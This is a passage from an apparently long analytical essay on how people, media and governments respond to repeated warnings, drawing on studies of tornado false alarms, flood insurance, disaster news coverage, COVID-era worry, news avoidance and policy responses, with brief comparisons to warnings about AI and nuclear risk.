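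In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people by telephone what they had done during a recent tornado or warning. The interviews took place within weeks of 17 such events, each in a different county. The study distinguished each county's actual false-alarm ratio from how common people thought false alarms were, and found that the two hardly matched. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the counties had ratios above 50%.

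Only the actual false-alarm ratio predicted behavior. Trainor and colleagues estimated by regression that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. It is odd that a ratio people could not report would affect what they did, but they may have absorbed it without being able to put a number on it, as people often do with frequencies. However, the study covered only 17 counties, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare, and the model did not adjust for tornado strength. A few counties where a weak storm coincided with a high ratio could have produced much of the result. The result is also less certain because only 11% of the sampled households responded.

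*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of warnings were false, but the actual average for their counties was 87 or 88%. As in the telephone survey, people's estimates were unrelated to the actual figures. But this time the actual figures did not predict whether people said they had acted, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they had.

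| What the researchers measured | When the actual ratio was higher | When people thought false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries in tornadoes, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| What 804 people said they did in a recent event | Less protective action | No detectable difference |
| What people in the Southeast remembered doing after an alert | No detectable difference | More protective action |

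Chance alone doesn't easily explain the disagreement over the actual ratio, because the surveys by Lim and colleagues were large enough that their margins of error exclude an 18% fall in the odds for each ten points. The range of ratios in their surveys is a better explanation. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, and many of the others lived in counties with ratios not far below 100%. People may lose some trust as the ratio rises from 50 to 75% and little more as it rises from 90 to 100%, in which case a survey confined to the top of the range would find no effect.

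The county ratios are also a poor measure of how reliable the warnings were. The average respondent's county had about 12 warnings in five years. If each warning had an 88% chance of being false, the chance that all 12 were false would be

$$0.88^{12}\approx 0.22$$

So about one such county in five would reach 100% by luck, even with forecasters no worse than those elsewhere. Random differences like these hide any real effect.

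The outcomes differ as well. Trainor and colleagues asked about one event in the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues asked about remembered alerts and counted collecting supplies as action. Deaths depend mostly on the few people in a tornado's path, especially those in flimsy housing. False alarms could raise the death toll by making a small share of them slower to shelter, without changing the survey answers of thousands of people whom no tornado hit.

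People who shelter every time have more wasted trips to the basement to remember, which may be why people who think false alarms are common also act more. The finding probably doesn't mean that false alarms encourage people to act. In the same surveys, respondents who rated the alerts as more accurate were also more likely to have acted, yet their accuracy ratings were almost unrelated to their ratings of false alarms. This is another reason for caution, because someone who follows the weather closely, or who tends to choose high numbers, could give high ratings to both. A survey of Nebraska undergraduates, cited by Lim and colleagues, instead found less sheltering among those who thought false alarms were common.

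Simmons and Sutter have the strongest evidence that false alarms do some harm, and laboratory experiments also found a small cry-wolf effect. But even a high false-alarm ratio does not seem to make most people stop listening. Lim and colleagues asked respondents who had not acted on an alert for their reasons, and 33% said they did not think the storm was a threat, while 11% said they did not believe the alert was accurate. After a false alarm, people reported relief and gratitude more than anger.

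How people understand false alarms may matter more than how many occur. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and a few of those thought forecasters were lying. In University College London's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Brenda Mackie advises agencies to explain each false alarm, because people who understand what happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. At the time of the telephone survey, the National Weather Service had no established way to tell the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

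### Flood insurance and a silent danger

Between floods, homeowners often receive no warnings, sometimes for decades, but they still have to decide each year whether to keep paying for insurance. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used records of all federal flood insurance policies in the United States to track coverage in communities after a major flood. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked at 9% above its earlier level the year after. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an increase. The same rise and fall followed when another flood came.

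Homeowners had little reason to change their minds so much. A flood does not change the price of a policy, and most communities have decades of flood records and detailed risk maps. A simplified version of the learning models that Gallagher compared shows what is strange about the pattern. Let *f* be 1 in a year with a flood and 0 in any other year, and let people estimate the yearly risk as a weighted average of the past:

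$$\hat p_T=\frac{\sum_{k\ge 0}\delta^k f_{T-k}}{\sum_{k\ge 0}\delta^k}$$

Every year counts equally if *δ* is 1, but if it is 0.8, each year counts 80% as much as the year after it. Suppose two towns have the same 50-year record, one floods in the 51st year, and neither floods in the next nine years.

| | Gap between the towns' estimates after the flood | Gap nine years later |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
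| Older years count for less | 20 points | 2.7 points |

With a full memory, the flood makes little difference, but most of that difference lasts. Homeowners behaved much more as if their memory faded, in which case the flood makes a large difference that mostly disappears within the decade. They were learning from years without floods, but much faster than the full record justified. Gallagher (2014) points out that they did so even though the maps already summarized the older information.

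A community's knowledge of past floods can fade even if nobody forgets them, because newcomers may know only about the floods since they arrived. The increase in insurance did fade faster in towns with growing populations than in shrinking ones. But Gallagher found no significant difference in how fast it faded between counties with more new arrivals each year and counties with fewer. His data count policies by community and don't follow households, so he could not tell whether people forgot or moved.

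Dropping the insurance may also have been reasonable. Most homeowners pay 30 to 40% more than the damage the government expects, to cover running the program, so a family that could afford the loss might sensibly go without. Buying a policy after a flood and dropping it several years later is harder to defend if the risk and the price haven't changed.

Insurance also rose in communities that had no flood but shared a television market with one that did. The increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. Within a television market, it didn't depend on distance from the flood or on whether the two communities had similar flood histories, although a flood in a similar place should be more informative. Local stations broadcast about three times as many stories about flooding when there was a major flood in their market, which suggests that homeowners were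 reacting more to the news coverage than to what the flood implied about their own risk.

### From sirens to distant dangers

Habituation explains Ukraine in 2022 fairly well, but it can't explain Kyiv in 2025 and 2026, where people heard the same siren for thousands of hours and then responded more as the attacks grew. Learning from quiet explains the homeowners' behavior if we add that people give recent years too much weight. None of these studies tests crowding out or loss of sponsors well, because a siren interrupts whatever else a person is doing, and the government that sounds it does not lose interest during a war.

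Sirens and warnings about AI differ in how soon people learn whether they were right, and also in what people can do about them. Someone who hears a siren knows what to do in the next ten minutes, while someone who reads that AI could cause a catastrophe usually has nothing in particular to do. Sirens can also be far more frequent. Ukrainians' response weakened under thousands of alerts in half a year, while the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has usually announced a new setting of the Doomsday Clock once a year at most. The Ukrainian results are therefore weak evidence that a few warnings a year wear people out. They are better evidence that people can recover from fatigue when they see the danger grow, though people may be unable to see this with a catastrophe that has never happened.

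Flood insurance is the closer comparison, since homeowners also have to prepare for something that probably won't happen this year. But floods return often enough to remind people. Over 18 years, 92% of the counties that Gallagher studied had at least one major flood, and the typical county had three. People have had no such reminder of nuclear war since 1945, and they have never had one of an AI catastrophe. The nearest equivalent would be a smaller disaster somewhere else. If people respond to it as homeowners responded to a flood on the local news, it would affect them less than a disaster of their own, and only for some years.

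## News coverage and competition between crises

After a flood, homeowners in unflooded towns in the same television market bought flood insurance, apparently because they saw the flood on the local news. Coverage of most disasters does not last long enough to keep reminding people. Danny Hayes, a political scientist at George Washington University, counted news stories that mentioned gun control after mass shootings in the United States. He found 945 in the week of the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, according to The Dish's *Our ADD Media* (2012), and within five weeks the number was nearly back to its earlier level. Coverage followed a similar pattern after the shootings in Tucson in 2011 and Aurora in 2012.

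The Trace (2018), a news site about gun violence, looked at coverage of seven later shootings and found an even faster decline. Stories about gun control peaked at about 2% of all articles in the first few days and were close to their usual level after two weeks. The faster decline may reflect a difference in method rather than shorter attention spans among journalists, because The Trace measured a share of articles and Hayes counted stories in a different set of outlets.

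Coverage of the disasters themselves falls just as quickly. Pew Research Center's *A different kind of disaster story* (2010) measured each event's share of the "newshole", the total space and time available for news.

| Event | Share of the news in the first week | Share a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech shooting, 2007 | 51% | 7% |
| Minneapolis bridge collapse, 2007 | 25% | about 6% |
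| West Virginia mine accident, 2010 | 17% | 3% |

Each story lost at least three-quarters of its coverage in a week. Coverage of the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which killed about a quarter of a million people, lasted longer. Its share of the news fell from 41% to 3% by the sixth week, an average loss of about 40% a week.

### Stories that keep producing news

The oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico killed far fewer people than the earthquake but stayed in the news for more than three months. From April 20 to July 28, 2010, it took up 22% of news coverage, almost twice as much as the economy. It was the top story in nine of those 14 weeks and never ranked below third. Coverage was heaviest, at 38%, during a four-week period that began more than a month after the explosion that started the spill.

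A shooting is over in minutes, but the well leaked until mid-July, and reporters had something new to cover nearly every day. At the end of May, for example, BP tried and failed to plug it with heavy mud, just as coverage was peaking.

Politicians can also supply new developments. Hayes expected the press to forget the December 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, as quickly as it had forgotten earlier shootings, and two weeks later it seemed to be doing so. But coverage surged again in mid-January, when President Obama announced executive actions on guns, and more than 60% of that week's stories about Newtown also mentioned gun control. Coverage rose again in April, when the Senate debated and blocked a bill to expand background checks.

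After the bill failed, little else revived coverage of gun control. Former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, who had survived the Tucson shooting, toured the country in July to promote new gun laws. Hayes (2013) found in *Will the Media Treat Navy Yard Like Newtown?* that coverage kept falling anyway. In September a gunman killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard, a few blocks from the Capitol. The press published 600 stories about gun control that week, less than half as many as in the week of the Senate vote. Hayes concluded in his review of the year for Good Authority that a tragedy holds the media's attention only when political action also seems possible.

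The 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, fits this less well. Gun control made up more than 2% of all articles for nearly three weeks, although Congress was not close to passing a major gun law. The student walkout and the March for Our Lives can't explain this early coverage, because they took place a month or more after the shooting. But the surviving students had begun campaigning within days, and they may have kept the issue in the news, as politicians did after Newtown.

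An issue can also become more prominent over decades even if each burst of coverage is short. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around* draws on about 4,500 letters to the editor spanning 40 years and finds that gun control went from an occasional subject to a lasting one. All of the growth came from people who favored regulation. The paper attributes this growth to a combination of regular mass shootings, efforts to loosen gun laws and growing partisan division. There are no similarly regular events to remind people of nuclear war.

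### How the Olympics affected disaster relief

The "fiscal cliff" may have crowded out gun control in the news after the Newtown shooting, although gun control had also faded after earlier shootings, when there was no fiscal cliff. Around New Year 2013, while Congress was fighting over taxes and spending, the phrase "fiscal cliff" appeared in the news four times as often as "gun control", according to The Dish's *Our ADD Media, Ctd* (2013). To measure crowding out, researchers need competing news whose timing is unrelated to the issue they are studying.

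Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The American government sent relief after 19% of them, and the evening news on the main television networks covered about 10%. Disasters in the news got relief more often, but that alone is weak evidence that coverage leads to relief, because a severe disaster is more likely to attract both reporters and aid. The study therefore used the Olympic Games as a source of competing news unrelated to a disaster's severity.

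The Olympics take up time on the news but do not make a flood in another country any more or less severe. Eisensee and Strömberg also measured what they call news pressure. For each day, they took the minutes that a typical broadcast spent on its first three stories, then averaged this over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, those stories took up an average of 16 and a half minutes. Neither the Olympics nor news pressure was related to how many people a disaster killed or affected, once the researchers allowed for the country, the type of disaster and the time of year.

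| Competing news | Change in the chance of coverage | Change in the chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster happens during the Olympics | −5 points | −6 points |
| The top three stories take 2.4 more minutes | −4 points | −3 points |

These effects are large, given that only one disaster in ten gets on the news and one in five gets relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster in the busiest news periods had to kill nearly six times as many as one in the quietest.

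If other news affects relief only by pushing the disaster off the air, the same figures also give the effect of coverage:

$$\text{effect of coverage on relief}=\frac{\text{fall in the chance of relief}}{\text{fall in the chance of coverage}}$$

Unrounded, the estimates are 0.74 using news pressure and 1.1 using the Olympics. Coverage can't raise the chance of relief by more than 100 percentage points, so the second figure is impossible and these estimates are clearly rough. Using both measures and adjusting for deaths, Eisensee and Strömberg put the effect at 68 points with a standard error of 25, which is consistent with anything from about 20 to 100 points.

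The 68-point effect of coverage applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to get relief regardless of coverage, and many small disasters had no chance of it. Across all disasters, the average effect of coverage is probably no more than 16 points.

Big news probably doesn't reduce relief mainly by distracting officials, although an ambassador preoccupied with a war could overlook a flood even if it was on television. Eisensee and Strömberg repeated the analysis without the busiest third of news periods each year, and the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, but it became much less precise. They also left out the four Summer Olympics that had caused political disputes, and the remaining Games reduced relief by as much as before.

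It is harder to say how far the result applies to other decisions. An American ambassador could declare a disaster alone, and until 2002 the declaration initially released at most $25,000. Governments decide more slowly about nuclear weapons or AI, and many more people take part. The networks also had only half an hour for news each evening, a tighter limit than a news website faces.

The networks also strongly preferred some kinds of disaster, covering about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage would have to kill almost 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one. That number is very uncertain because the data include only 38 food shortages, but the preference is clear. Even a famine that kills more people than an eruption seldom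 has a single day on which it becomes news.

### Does worry run out?

People who hear less about a danger may worry less about it. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. Under a parallel hypothesis, the "finite pool of attention", the same is true of how much people notice, discuss and think about each threat. Researchers could test both hypotheses during COVID-19, which suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about.

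*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, while the pandemic continued. An unusual event can therefore bring attention back to an issue before a competing crisis subsides.

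British Twitter users also talked less about climate change during the pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, found the word "climate" in 0.145% of nearly 124 million British tweets in the year before March 2020, and in 0.064% over the following six months. The share was lower in every month of the pandemic period than in any month before it. Only 1.5% of tweets contained the word "covid", so an increase in the total number of tweets from these alone could not explain the fall.

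Evensen and colleagues also surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. After three months of lockdown, respondents' views on climate change had hardly changed. If worry were finite, they should have taken it less seriously. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not differ significantly between the surveys. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had also become slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

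In June 2020 the respondents also said whether climate change or COVID-19 was the bigger threat to the future.

| Future of | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

The surveys have two weaknesses as a test of worry. They asked people how serious they thought the problem was, and someone can consider a problem serious without feeling anxious about it. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires also took place between the two surveys. These events might have raised concern about as much as the pandemic lowered it, although people who had heard of them had not changed their views more than others.

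Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about worry. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The supplement to an earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, shows how answers changed with the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases.

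| Subject | Change in worry | Change in how much people thought about it |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Terrorism | No detectable change | −0.02 |

Worry about the economy and jobs rose along with worry about the virus. If people had already been worrying as much as they could, some other worry should have fallen, but worry about terrorism stayed the same and worry about climate change rose slightly. The declines in thought were also small, much smaller than one would expect from the fall in shared links. People may keep thinking about an issue after they stop posting about it.

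Limited time probably explains most of the difference between attention and worry. Someone who spends an evening reading about the virus can't spend the same evening reading about melting glaciers, but can worry about both. Fear of one danger may even increase fear of another, which psychologists call affect generalization. Sisco and colleagues found that some people saw the pandemic and climate change as related, but this did not fully explain why worry about the two rose together.

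### Why the tweets tell a different story

Unlike the surveys, the emotional language of tweets seems to support the idea of a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analyzes nearly 24 million posts about climate change from 2018 to 2022, using three lists of words that express emotion. When COVID-19 surged, climate tweets contained less fear and anxiety, even after adjustments for hurricanes, wildfires, the presidential election and news coverage of climate change. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

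But the tone of tweets can change because different people are posting. Suppose ordinary users send 600 climate tweets a day, 30% of them fearful, and researchers and organizations send another 400, 10% of them fearful. Overall, 22% of the tweets are fearful. Then COVID-19 surges and ordinary users post only 200 climate tweets a day, while the researchers and organizations still post 400. The fearful share falls to about 17%, even though nobody has become less afraid. Following the same users over time would show how much of the decline came from changes in who was posting.

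Both results may also be correct. A survey question brings climate change to mind and measures concern about it, while tweets record what people felt strongly enough to write unprompted. During the pandemic, people may have felt less fear about the climate from day to day but been just as worried as before when an interviewer raised the subject.

Worry does sometimes fall when other troubles grow. Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* describes an analysis of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, which found that concern about climate change tended to fall in hard economic times. A rise in unemployment could reduce it sharply in the short term. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. But their survey did not test what happens when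 a crisis leaves many people without an income, because the British government was still paying the wages of millions of idle workers in June 2020.

The pandemic studies are better evidence for a finite pool of attention than for a finite pool of worry. They also all concern climate change, which people had been discussing for decades. Concern about a newer danger might fall more when a crisis interrupts the discussion, because people have not yet formed firm opinions about it.

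### Crisis fatigue and news avoidance

People can also turn away from the news altogether. Crisis fatigue is withdrawal from news or action after exposure to many crises. Unlike someone who has become habituated, a person with crisis fatigue may look away because the news still upsets them. Crisis fatigue has no standard test, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of news avoidance.

The best-known survey of news avoidance is conducted annually by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, and covers 48 countries and territories. In the latest figures, from the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), 42% of people say they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017 but close to the 40% of 2025. The lead author calls avoidance basically unchanged over the past year. The question measures an attitude as much as a behavior, so someone who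 says she avoids the news may still read a good deal of it.

The Reuters Institute distinguishes two kinds of news avoiders. Consistent avoiders tend to have little interest in news and less education. Selective avoiders feel overloaded and protect themselves by avoiding news at certain times or on certain subjects. Only selective avoiders fit the idea of crisis fatigue well. A 51-year-old British woman quoted in the Institute's *Overview and key findings* (2025) described "enormous and overwhelming horrific situations left, right and centre."

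The reasons people give for avoiding news offer some support for fatigue. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026) lists the main reasons from the 2025 survey: the effect on their mood (39%), the amount of news (31%), too much coverage of war and conflict (30%) and too much politics (29%). The amount of news comes closest to fatigue, since even a single frightening story can spoil someone's mood. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that 39% of people in the 2024 survey felt worn out by the amount of news, up from 28% in 2019.

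Distrust seems to explain more of the difference in avoidance between countries. In 2025, 60% of Greeks avoided the news and only 22% trusted it, while Nordic countries combined low avoidance with some of the highest trust. News of wars and disasters reaches all of these countries, so the number of crises alone can't explain the gap. But avoidance barely rose between 2025 and 2026, even though overall trust fell from 40% to 37%, its lowest level since the surveys began. Avoidance also rose noticeably in Denmark and Norway, which the Institute thinks may have been related to the news at the time.

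Powerlessness matters too. Younger people were more likely to say they felt powerless about problems such as climate change and economic insecurity. Others said there was nothing they could do with the information, a complaint Belshaw shares in *There's nothing they can do with the information*. Under the theory of rational inattention, this is a sensible reason to stop reading, even for people who aren't exhausted.

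The surveys can't show how much each cause contributes, because the same person may be tired, distrustful and powerless at once. A better study would follow the same people for a year or two to see whether they avoid the news more after a run of crises, and whether those who feel able to do something avoid it less. Some of the retreat from news may also be crowding out rather than avoidance. Interest in news has fallen by about 15 percentage points in five years, and the Institute attributes part of that to everything else on people's phones that competes for their time.

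Eisensee and Strömberg also looked for fatigue among journalists and found the opposite. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Editors may have seen a second earthquake as part of a larger story. But three days is too short to show how coverage changes after months of bad news.

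Publishers have started designing products for tired readers. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* has an app with a button that filters out difficult stories. The filter may keep some people reading who would otherwise give up on the news, but it will probably also remove warnings of catastrophe.

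## How governments respond to warnings

Officials can't filter out bad news as easily as newspaper readers can. Meyer points out in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) that scientists seldom encounter warnings in their work, while senior officials get them from every direction, usually with a request for money. Officials therefore learn to ask who would benefit from a warning, and they often suspect that someone is trying to manipulate them.

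In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that governments ignore most signals for long periods and then overreact to a few. They call this disproportionate information processing.

### Sudden changes in budgets

Jones and Baumgartner think that officials fix on one indicator of a problem and neglect the rest. A government that handled information well would follow many indicators, give each a sensible weight, and adjust its policy as the total changed. Instead, errors build up until something forces officials to look, and then they rush to catch up. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, but they treated it as irrelevant until news organizations published photographs of the abuse in 2004.

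Jones and Baumgartner used the US federal budget to study how the government responds to information, because nobody can list everything a government was told. They plotted the yearly percentage changes in every budget category from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation, on a single chart. If officials had given many independent signals similar weights, the changes should have formed a bell curve. Instead, the chart has a much taller peak of small changes, fewer moderate changes, and far more enormous ones than a bell curve would have.

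A simulation shows how fixing on one indicator could produce this shape. Jones and Baumgartner drew 10,000 random values for each of five indicators and combined them into weighted sums. They then measured the kurtosis of the sums, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. With equal weights, the kurtosis was 2.94. When one indicator got 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, it rose to 5.65.

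But other processes can produce the same shape. Suppose the yearly changes in every program follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in half the programs and 25 in the other half. The kurtosis of all the changes together is

$$3\times\frac{\tfrac12\,(5^4+25^4)}{\left[\tfrac12\,(5^2+25^2)\right]^2}\approx 5.6$$

That is almost the same as in the simulation, though nobody in this example has fixated on anything. Some large changes are also proportionate. The United States raised defense spending steeply after North Korea invaded the South in 1950, which is hard to call an overreaction to a minor signal. The budget record is good evidence that governments act in bursts, but weaker evidence that the bursts are mistakes.

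Institutions add to the delay, because a decision takes time, bargaining and votes. In the simplest version of Jones and Baumgartner's model, the response *R* depends on the strength of the signal *S*, the benefit *b* of acting on it, and the cost *C* of reaching a decision:

$$R=bS-C$$

If *b* is 1 and the cost *C* is 4, signals of 1, 2 or 3 produce no response and a signal of 6 produces a response of 2. Jones and Baumgartner add that the cost isn't really fixed. Opponents may block a moderate change, but when the signal becomes very strong, some of them join the winning side and push for an even larger change.

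*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that this friction increases at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A legislature can therefore hold hearings about a danger long before it changes a law or a budget. But friction can't be the whole explanation, because *Why are policy agendas punctuated* (Walgrave and Vliegenthart) reports that researchers have found the same bursts in protest demonstrations, which need no committee's approval.

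### From the front page to Congress

Budget data show only the government's response. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) also measures news coverage, one source of the signals governments receive. It compares each domestic topic's share of front-page stories in the *New York Times* with its share of congressional hearings in the following months, using 31,034 stories and 15,435 hearings from 1996 to 2006.

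When a topic's average share of the front page over three months was one percentage point higher, its share of hearings the next month was 0.26 points higher. The difference was 0.39 points if one of the three months had included a "media storm", and 0.53 points if two had. Coverage of a subject counted as a media storm if it jumped by at least 150% in a week, filled at least a fifth of the front page, and lasted a week or more.

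This supports the idea that Congress reacts more strongly to each story once coverage is intense. But the same estimates subtract 2.4 points for each month with a storm, so a storm won't necessarily bring extra hearings. The table combines the two effects.

| Topic's share of the front page over three months | Added share of hearings, no storm | Added share of hearings, storm in one month |
|---|---|---|
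| 10% | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 5.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 30% | 7.8 points | 9.4 points |

A media storm increases the number of congressional hearings on a topic only when the topic takes up more than about 18% of the front page, and the average topic took up 3%. Even then, Congress may be reacting to the events behind the stories rather than to the coverage, as Walgrave and colleagues acknowledge.

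The study also included Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, and the public's answers in one month had no detectable effect on hearings the next. A danger that 1% of Americans name can evidently still get a hearing if it is in the news. But the study left out defense and foreign affairs, so it doesn't show whether this holds for nuclear weapons.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

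Politicians can easily hold a hearing, but spending money on a disaster that may never happen is harder to justify to voters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of a county's vote. Nationally, it took about $27,000 in relief to win one more vote. Preparedness spending, such as flood control and emergency training, won no detectable votes.

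Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a term, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two terms, so the saving per dollar was

$$\frac{0.00105\times 47{,}000\text{ million}}{0.01\times 670\text{ million}}\approx 7.37$$

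Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year term. The total came to about $15 after counting later terms and allowing for interest and for wear on levees and equipment. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone means the first-term figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. These figures are also averages, so the next project might save less if governments had already built the most useful ones.

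Healy and Malhotra estimate that a president who spent $291 million on disaster preparedness, about a dollar per American in 2000, would leave the country about $4 billion better off but win no votes. Spending the same amount on relief would win about 11,000 votes. That is too few in an election with 100 million voters to fully explain why the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Officials also have to answer televised pleas for help after a hurricane, but face no such pleas to repair an old levee beforehand.

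Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so crediting the wrong president doesn't fully explain their response. They rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to people, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it funded debris removal. Almost no preparedness money goes directly to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would reward it if it did. A later study, summarized in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), suggests that opponents lack information about the benefits of preparedness rather than experience of disasters. If so, explaining the benefits might win some of them over before another disaster.

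A disaster elsewhere can also change voters' minds for a while. In early 2005, experts called flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb." After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including most voters in Los Angeles County, which had little to gain. In New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as the top concern in rebuilding. The later question allowed only one answer, but that can't account for most of the drop.

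When governments lose interest in a warning, the effects can appear decades later. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a project to strengthen the levees and expected to finish it by 1978. The project was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

### Credibility, timing and something to do

A warning must persuade officials if they are to act before a disaster. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) studied how the American, British and German governments and three international organizations received warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. They reject the common view that good warnings are plentiful and politicians simply lack the will to act.

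Most of the documents that later writers cite as warnings of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda did not contain a warning, according to the book's chapter on Rwanda, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019). They reported worrying signs in an ambiguous situation, and the signs look clearer to people who know what followed. Rwanda is nonetheless the usual example of ignored warnings, because governments did little to stop the genocide. The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), adds that analysts often hid a warning inside a routine report or hedged it until it was hard to recognize.

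The credibility of the person giving a warning matters most in getting officials to notice it. Officials listen to people they know, who have been right before and who broadly share their political outlook. A stranger can partly compensate by writing with others or going through an adviser officials already trust. Preferring familiar people saves time, but officials may then dismiss an accurate warning because it came from a political opponent.

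A warning is well timed when officials have room on their agenda and a relevant experience in mind. In 2001 Western governments acted early to prevent ethnic war in Macedonia, partly because they had just been through one in Kosovo. But recent experience can also mislead officials. Before COVID-19, European officials had planned for influenza, and many remembered that critics had accused Britain of overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009. Many Asian governments, by contrast, had more dangerous viruses in mind.

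A warning also needs to come with something officials can do. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London impressed the British government with a model that estimated deaths under several policies. But a warner who proposes something that seems politically impossible loses credibility, and British officials at first considered a lockdown inconceivable. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) advises organizations with no credible proposal to concentrate on accurate reporting. Meyer later urged warners to challenge narrow ideas of what is feasible. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but an expert who has only one meeting with a minister may have to choose between them.

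Even credible senior officials did not succeed quickly with their warnings. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) follows two who warned about Darfur, a region of Sudan. One was Mukesh Kapila, the top United Nations official in the country, who repeatedly tried to alert his superiors and then risked his career by speaking out on BBC radio in March 2004. The book counts Darfur as a successful warning because governments noticed and accepted it. But the war had already been going on for a year by then, so the warning did not prevent it.

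Much of the evidence comes from interviews. *Outside-In Warnings* (2019) describes the book's research on campaign groups, which included 281 of them. People may remember their own warnings as clearer than they were, though checking their accounts against written documents helps. A larger problem is that all four conflicts turned violent. Without similar research on wars that were predicted but never happened, nobody can tell how often officials are right to ignore a warning. Persuasion also has limits. The United Nations has become better at early warning since the Rwandan genocide, but it still failed to respond adequately to the war that began in Ethiopia in 2020.

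### Pandemic money before and after COVID-19

Public health experts describe the funding of pandemic preparedness as a cycle of "panic and neglect". The US Congress approved about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006, when officials feared that bird flu would start spreading between people. It approved $7.65 billion during the swine flu pandemic in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. In February 2016, as the Zika virus spread through the Americas, the White House asked for $1.9 billion. Congress took until late September to approve $1.1 billion, and in the meantime officials took more than $500 million from the remaining Ebola money.

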